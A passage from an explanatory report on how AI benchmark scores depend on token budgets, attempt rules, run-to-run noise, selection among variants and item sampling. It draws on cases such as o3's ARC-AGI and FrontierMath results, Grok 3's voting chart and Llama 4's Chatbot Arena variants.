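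The reported gain also depends on the starting budget. Published budgets for Terminal-Bench range from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens, and the table gives the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both figures can be right if most of the rise comes early, but readers would judge the budget's importance very differently depending on which one they saw.

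To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g=\frac{S(T)-S(T/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $T$ is the largest budget tested and $g$ is the growth in points per tenfold increase. Growth counts as weak if $g$ is below 1, so a curve that gains more than about 0.3 points in its last doubling is considered still rising. All six models on Terminal-Bench passed that mark at 10 million tokens. But two late successes would be enough to pass it, because each model made 430 runs there under each feedback condition.

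Hacking tests have given some of the clearest evidence that larger token budgets improve results. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their private tasks. Models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

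The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. McFadyen and colleagues ran five models on it with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at 100 million. The oldest and newest had leveled off, the oldest apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newest because it was already completing most of the steps.

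The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time. For the best models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The trend among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, where newer models have the most to gain.

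More tokens don't help on every task. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computing is most useful where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI and Irregular also mention results from the evaluator METR suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

### An invented example of two models changing places

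In this invented example, a company will add security measures if a model solves at least 35% of 100 hacking tasks. It tests two models, Alder and Rowan.

| Budget per task | Alder | Rowan | Maximum cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 24% | 14% | $1 |
| 10 million tokens | 27% | 28% | $10 |
| 50 million tokens | 27% | 37% | $50 |
| 100 million tokens | 27% | 41% | $100 |

At 1 million tokens, both models are well below the threshold and Alder looks more dangerous. At 10 million they are level, and by 50 million Rowan has crossed the threshold. Over the last doubling in tokens, Alder's curve is flat but Rowan gained 4 points, so Rowan's $g$ is about 13 and even 41% is a lower bound on what it could do. AISI and Irregular give a similar illustration in which a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

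In AISI's real tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would deter few attackers. Evaluation is expensive because testers need many tasks and several runs of each.

Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every run used its full budget, Rowan's cost per success would rise from about $7 at the smallest budget to $244 at the largest. The smallest budget looks like the best value only because easy tasks dominate the average. A task that Rowan never solves with 1 million tokens has no cost per success at that budget. AISI and Irregular therefore calculated the measure on difficult tasks, where it fell at first as larger budgets produced successes, then rose as the extra tokens went to runs that would not succeed.

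### OpenAI's o3, from December 2024 to April 2025

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced record scores on two benchmarks for o3, a model it had not yet released. ARC-AGI-1, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of problems that take specialist mathematicians hours or days. Four months later the public version of o3 scored much lower on both.

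| Date | Version of o3 | Benchmark | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | Preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview | FrontierMath, run by OpenAI | Very high, amount not given | 25.2% |
| April 2025 | Released | ARC-AGI-1 | Low setting | 41% |
| April 2025 | Released | ARC-AGI-1 | Medium setting | 53% |
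| April 2025 | Released | FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI | Epoch AI's own set-up | about 10% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks in its first run and 5.7 billion in its second. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. The second run used about 170 times as many tokens and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of roughly 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

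The cost of the larger run was harder to establish. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted on the day of the announcement that ARC Prize gave no price for the high-compute runs, only that they used about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 a task. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that it later raised this to perhaps $30,000, because it had come to think the price of another model, o1-pro, was a better guide. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, which gives $4,560. The number of tokens was the same in all three estimates.

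The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the next-best model managed about 2%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, did mention the computing conditions in the livestream, where, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, he said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The BusinessGhana article also notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score, and it doesn't accuse the company of lying.

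Epoch AI and OpenAI gave compatible explanations for the later drop. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing, and notes that OpenAI's run covered 180 problems while Epoch AI's covered 290. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and everyday use. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, concluded that readers should check version numbers.

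ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), citing details from OpenAI, reports that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing available, could also process images, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 75.7% to 53% came from the smaller computing budget.

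Epoch AI's lower figure of 10% was also obtained under a token limit. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token budget tenfold, to 1 million, because models were increasingly running out. The limit for o3 in April was therefore presumably about 100,000 tokens per problem, and the 10% is a score at that budget, just as OpenAI's 25.2% is specific to the budget OpenAI used.

Some also suspected that OpenAI's access to the benchmark had helped o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later check that found no clear sign of an advantage, but it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, so it doesn't settle the question for o3. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest.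 In the hardest tier, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at its high setting, where the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong, as ARC Prize did for the seven missing at medium effort, would give a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because the model returned too few answers. The 82% was probably also inflated, since the tasks it answered tended to be the easier ones.

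### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Newer models score far higher than o3. Epoch AI replaced the FrontierMath problems with a second version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so older scores aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has saturated both that tier and ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to the puzzles used to test o3.

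*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a disclaimer on Astra's launch page that describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort". The page changed several times in its first days. Its figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, or 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41 private problems. The page's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might reverse that change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

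The scaffold affects ARC-AGI-3 results more than the reasoning setting does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two scaffolds. Between requests, the standard one keeps only the notes the model selects, while the other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
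| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, the maximum setting scored highest and cost the least, so a reader who used cost to measure effort would rank the settings backwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used results from two different test conditions.

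### How to report effort

The reasoning setting and the budget should appear beside the score. The budget should include any limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and what happens when a run reaches them. AISI asks evaluators to disclose all four limits. Epoch AI does this well for FrontierMath. It publishes the full prompt, which sets a limit of 1 million tokens and forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. In its change log for the first version, Epoch AI also discloses that it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models after raising the budget, so readers can tell that some older scores came from a tighter limit.

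Cost per task helps buyers, but prices change, as the o3 cost estimates did, so reports should also include the token count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can compare models at a similar cost. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing successive models over the same wide range of budgets.

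The record of what the testers tried should include the settings they discarded and the items they used for tuning. A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret can still give evidence of its strength by comparing it with the best open scaffold, using the same model and a public benchmark.

Readers need to know whether the score had stopped rising as the budget grew. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Until such standards exist, a tester can report the gain from the last doubling of the budget. For the invented model Rowan, the whole disclosure could read: "Rowan solved 41% of 100 tasks at high reasoning effort, with up to 100 million tokens and $100 per task, after we tried twelve prompts and three scaffolds on separate items. The last doubling of the budget added 4 points, so a larger budget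 would probably raise the score."

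## How many attempts were made and which were reported

When a model answers the same question several times, evaluators have to choose how to combine the answers into one score. The o3 preview produced 1,024 samples for each ARC-AGI-1 task in its larger run, so comparing its score with that of a model that answered once also meant comparing different ways of sampling and scoring. Developers similarly have to choose which result to report when they test several runs or versions of a model and publish only one.

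### Five attempt rules

Besides first-try accuracy (pass@1) and at least one success in k tries (pass@k), testers use three other attempt rules. The strictest, pass^k, requires all k tries to succeed. With a majority vote, testers grade only the most common of k answers. In best-of-n with a selector, a program or a second model picks one of n answers for grading.

Testers usually estimate pass@k and pass^k from a larger set of samples. If a system answers a task n times and gets it right c times, the standard estimates, as given by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, are

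$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 samples, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For five tries there are 252 sets, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because no set of five answers can be all successes when only three samples succeeded. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all the tasks.

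A tester could instead put the 30% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83% for five tries. Averaged over many repeated experiments, this shortcut gives too low a value, whereas the standard estimator gives the correct one. Ten samples still give only a rough estimate for a single task.

| Attempt rule | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| First try (pass@1) | Choosing a chatbot whose users will read one answer |
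| Any of k tries (pass@k) | Judging a danger when an attacker can keep trying, or buying a tool whose output is cheap to check |
| All k tries (pass^k) | Letting an agent do the same job repeatedly without supervision |
| Majority vote | Buying a product that takes the same vote before it answers |
| Best-of-n with a selector | Buying a product that includes the same selector |

A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run five candidate programs and keep the one that passes, but a patient with five different diagnoses can't check them this way. Best-of-n includes the selection of an answer in the test. A perfect selector would reach pass@n, while one that chose at random would do no better than pass@1.

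The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the model's errors are spread. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are spread over many different answers, a vote among 64 samples will almost always be right. If its errors are all the same wrong answer, the vote will be right only about 5% of the time, although pass@64 is practically 100%. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it suits mathematics competitions better than essays.

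### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 xAI announced its model Grok 3 with a chart of results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% at "cons@64", which means a majority vote (consensus) among 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the score without the vote as 77.3%, so voting added 16 points.

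An OpenAI employee objected that the chart had no 64-sample result for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. He posted a chart of the previous year's AIME results in support.

The reply addresses the charge that xAI had done something unusual, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Grok 3 had 64 tries at each question and o3-mini-high had one, regardless of who had drawn such charts before. xAI did name its attempt rule in the announcement, so a reader who knew the term could discount the 93.3%, but still couldn't work out what o3-mini-high would have scored with voting, because the gain from voting differs between models.

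Voting or selection can also be part of the product. For Grok 4, released later in 2025, Scientific American reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for a version that runs several agents on a question. For customers of the multi-agent version, 44.4% is a first-try score, since they ask once and get one answer. It would be misleading only if readers compared it with a rival's single-agent result or mistook it for the cheaper version's score.

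Companies now explain more about where their comparison figures come from. *The table was honest*, a commentator's blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes the August 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6, in which rivals led on seven of the ten benchmarks. According to the table's footnote, xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each rival. Under this rule, as under Meta's similar one, the scores in one row can still come from different numbers of attempts. Marie lists the sampling strategy among the details mostly missing from the launch tables of September 2026.

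### Accuracy and reliability

A system that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row if each try is independent (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). An 80% average over a whole benchmark isn't enough to determine this kind of reliability. One agent might complete the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, while another has an 80% chance on each of the 100. Both have a pass@1 of 80%. The share of tasks completed on all eight tries (pass^8) is 80% for the first agent and about 17% for the second. The share completed at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is still 80% for the first but nearly 100% for the second.

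The owner of the first agent can find the 20 tasks it fails and give them to a person, but the owner of the second has no such list and would have to check everything. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for running every task several times, and recommends publishing how much each task's results vary.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran open models ten times on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold used to train it, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). The stronger Devstral-2, in a simpler scaffold, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Devstral-2's score was less than twice DeepSWE-preview's under pass@1 but about three times as high under pass^5, the measure more relevant to a buyer who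 needs an unattended agent.

Newer models show the same pattern on harder work. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation tasks for businesses, includes three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold. The agent solved an average of 29 of the 107 tasks per run. It solved 47 at least once, but only 14 in all three runs.

Reliability doesn't necessarily improve as fast as accuracy. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. That measure also covers whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and recognises when it is likely to fail. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the findings predate the current generation of models.

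### How much identical runs differ

The most thorough measurement of run-to-run variation comes from the same SWE-bench Verified experiment. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

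The runs differed even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next token. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks highest. Every later step then builds on different text. In one pair of runs on a fault in Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B's outputs matched for the first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

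The lower temperature also reduced some scores. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. A tester who chose 0 to make the result repeatable would have measured an average score 11 points lower, and the results would still have varied between runs.

*WatchPoint* (2026) reports chance variation in a different kind of work, building websites. Two of its set-ups were identical until the first attempt had failed, so any difference in first-try results had to be due to chance. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. In a second pair of runs with another model, 12.7% did. Most such changes cancel out when averaged over many tasks. If the 113 changes were independent, they would typically move the overall score by only about one point. Scores on small sets of tasks changed much more,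 with one project's score falling from 60% to 25%.

A steady average can therefore hide results that vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on a coding benchmark, and its overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Either model could have come out ahead, depending on which run of each was published.

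The number of runs needed to compare two agents follows from the size of the variation. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the real difference between the agents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$r=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues report. A ten-point difference needs only one run. All these runs use the same tasks, so the calculation leaves out the separate uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

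Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. If agents were as inconsistent on DeepSWE's 113 tasks as on SWE-bench Verified's 500, the standard deviation between runs would be about 3 points. The 1.7 points separating the top three models in the September 2026 launch tables could then easily be due to chance, even if every company had used the same scaffold.

### The best of many

Noise does little harm to an average of many runs, but it inflates a result that someone picked for being the highest. Suppose n variants of a model have the same true score μ, and each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest measured score is then, on average,

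$$E[\max]=\mu+e_n\sigma,\qquad e_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}dx$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The multiplier $e_n$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about two standard deviations above its true level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a gain of 3 points without any improvement in the model.

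Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's expected lead over the average variant splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{e_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}}_{\text{real advantage}}+\underbrace{e_n\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

When noise is as large as the real differences between variants, half the winner's lead is luck. A fresh test of the winner removes the luck on average and leaves the real advantage. Without one, readers need to know how many variants were tried. When researchers try many training settings and publish the best result, a method can look superior because its inventors searched longer. To address this, Jesse Dodge and colleagues recommended in *Show Your Work* (2019) that researchers report the expected best result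 for a given number of trials. Preregistration is another remedy, because it commits testers in advance to the run that will count.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models, Chatbot Arena was the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, converts the votes into ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to about 52%.

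Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, gave "an experimental chat version" of Maverick a rating of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's fine print described this version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The downloadable Maverick was a different model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had openly labelled the ranked version as experimental, but many users assumed it was the public one.

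LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also added the public version to the ranking, where it was 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many of the models above it were only slightly ahead, so the 30-place gap between the versions exaggerates their difference in quality.

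Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive but adds that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

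### The dispute over private variants

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, plus 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Companies could see each variant's rating privately and publish only the model they chose. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

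They also tested how much a second entry could help. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within the expected noise. That is correct, but noise of this size lets a company gain by entering more than once. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January.

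The two sides disagreed most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points in their summary of findings, but put the gain from 20 variants at about 50 in their description of the simulation. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants by the formula for the best of n, and the second requires about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

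As a rough check, if the margins on the identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 21 points too high. This is closer to LMArena's estimate than to the figure of 100, but still enough to pass several rivals. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final ratings, so they could not calculate how much selection had helped Meta.

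Luck alone is unlikely to explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd, because Meta had entered a model tuned to Arena's voters and released a different one. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, and that it publishes only the rating of the model a company releases. Willison answered that companies still have a reason to enter dozens of models and withdraw all but the highest-scoring one, which hides how well the rest performed. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Two Year Celebration* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

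### What Arena changed

LMArena made its first changes in mid-2025. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it started a public list of retired models in June and promised from July to share all the votes behind the public ranking, so that others could reproduce it. It also wrote into the rules that every developer may test several variants before release.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change most relevant to selection, a "preliminary" label added to the leaderboard on September 18, 2025. The label marks any model that its developer first tested anonymously, and it stays until enough people have voted on the public release. LMArena had originally planned the label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, so the final rule is stricter. New votes reduce the part of a rating that came from luck, but they remove it fully only if Arena discards the earlier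 votes. If it pooled 3,000 early votes with 3,000 new ones, about half of an 11-point excess would remain.

Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a public rating before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

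Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit each company to a small number of variants, for example three at a time. Arena still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The preliminary label shows that a company tested a model anonymously before release, but not how many other variants it tested.

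## Which questions were asked and how answers were scored

Running a test many times shows how much a model's score varies on the same questions, but not how much it would vary on different ones. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written. The answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are already known, so a model's score on them is useful mainly as evidence of how well it would do on similar science questions.

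Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, give the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. If $p_i$ is the chance that a model answers item $i$ correctly, then

$$A_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\qquad\qquad A_{\text{generalized}}=E[p_i]$$

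where the expectation runs over the whole population of similar items. The two estimates usually come out close together, but their margins of error differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score $S$ into two parts. With $n$ independent items, each marked right or wrong and answered $K$ times,

$$\text{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

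The first term is the variance from the choice of questions, and the second is the variance from randomness in the answers. Only the second matters for benchmark accuracy, and only it shrinks when testers repeat the run. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, a second run cuts the total variance by a third. Further runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds in total, so reducing it beyond that takes more questions.

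Developers' margins of error sometimes leave out some of the variation between problems. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives 95% intervals calculated by resampling a model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI discloses that this method doesn't capture all the variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow. The intervals are reasonable for accuracy on the benchmark, but too narrow for the model's general skill in biology or hacking.

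### An interval for 83 out of 100

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with one try at each, and the questions are an independent random sample. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval for generalized accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.83$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$, this is (0.849 ± 0.076)/1.038, or about 74% to 89%. The simpler formula Miller gives, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, yields 76% to 90%. The two methods agree more closely as the number of questions grows.

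A second model that gets 87 of the 100 questions right is not clearly better than the first, which got 83. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point deficit to a 14-point lead. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 83% and 87% would require about 1,250 questions per model.

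Miller recommends comparing the models question by question when both have answered the same set, because they tend to get the same questions wrong and the shared difficulty cancels out. This helps, but not enough to show that the second model is better here. Even in the most favourable case, where it gets right everything the first did plus four more, only those four questions separate the models. If the models were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight by chance.

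### What NIST's mixed models estimate

The averages above use each model's results in isolation. NIST's alternative is to fit one statistical model, a generalized linear mixed model, to all the results at once. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the chance that language model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly, $\theta_m$ is the model's underlying ability and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. An item that nearly every model fails has a low $b_i$. Generalized accuracy is the average predicted chance over the whole distribution of $b_i$, not only over the items on the test. Calculating it requires extra assumptions, for example that the $b_i$ values follow a bell curve, and the intervals will be badly wrong if those assumptions are.

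Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report* compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. All gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model produced the narrowest intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, was valid for generalized accuracy but overstated the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the 198 questions but not in generalized accuracy, so the results can support a claim that one model beat the other on GPQA-Diamond without showing that it is better at science questions of that kind.

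The method also provides information about the questions themselves. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Their results varied more between questions on the table task and more between repeated runs of the same question on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore do more than extra questions to steady the logic score, and the reverse is true for the table score.

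### Related items carry less information

The calculation for 83 out of 100 assumed that the questions were independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about the same passage can provide little more information than one.

If items come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

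$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 100 questions were about 20 passages, with five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the same passage. The margin of error around 83% then grows by a factor of 1.7, from about 7 points to about 13.

Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was 1.10, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine how much precision is lost.

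### What a report has to name

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which items the tester used, because a model's scores on a benchmark and on a subset of it can differ by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on its subset SWE-bench Verified, with the best open scaffold in each case.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good model of how to disclose versions and exclusions. It numbers each version of the evaluation, lists the changes, and notes that an upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly. It also explains that Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that its own exclusions would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard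 by only 0.1 points. Without such an estimate, readers who see that a model solved 75% of 477 tasks can tell only that it would score between 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

The language of the items also matters, whether human or programming, because an average over ten languages can hide a poor result in one. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, whereas the public part of SWE-Bench Pro also covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

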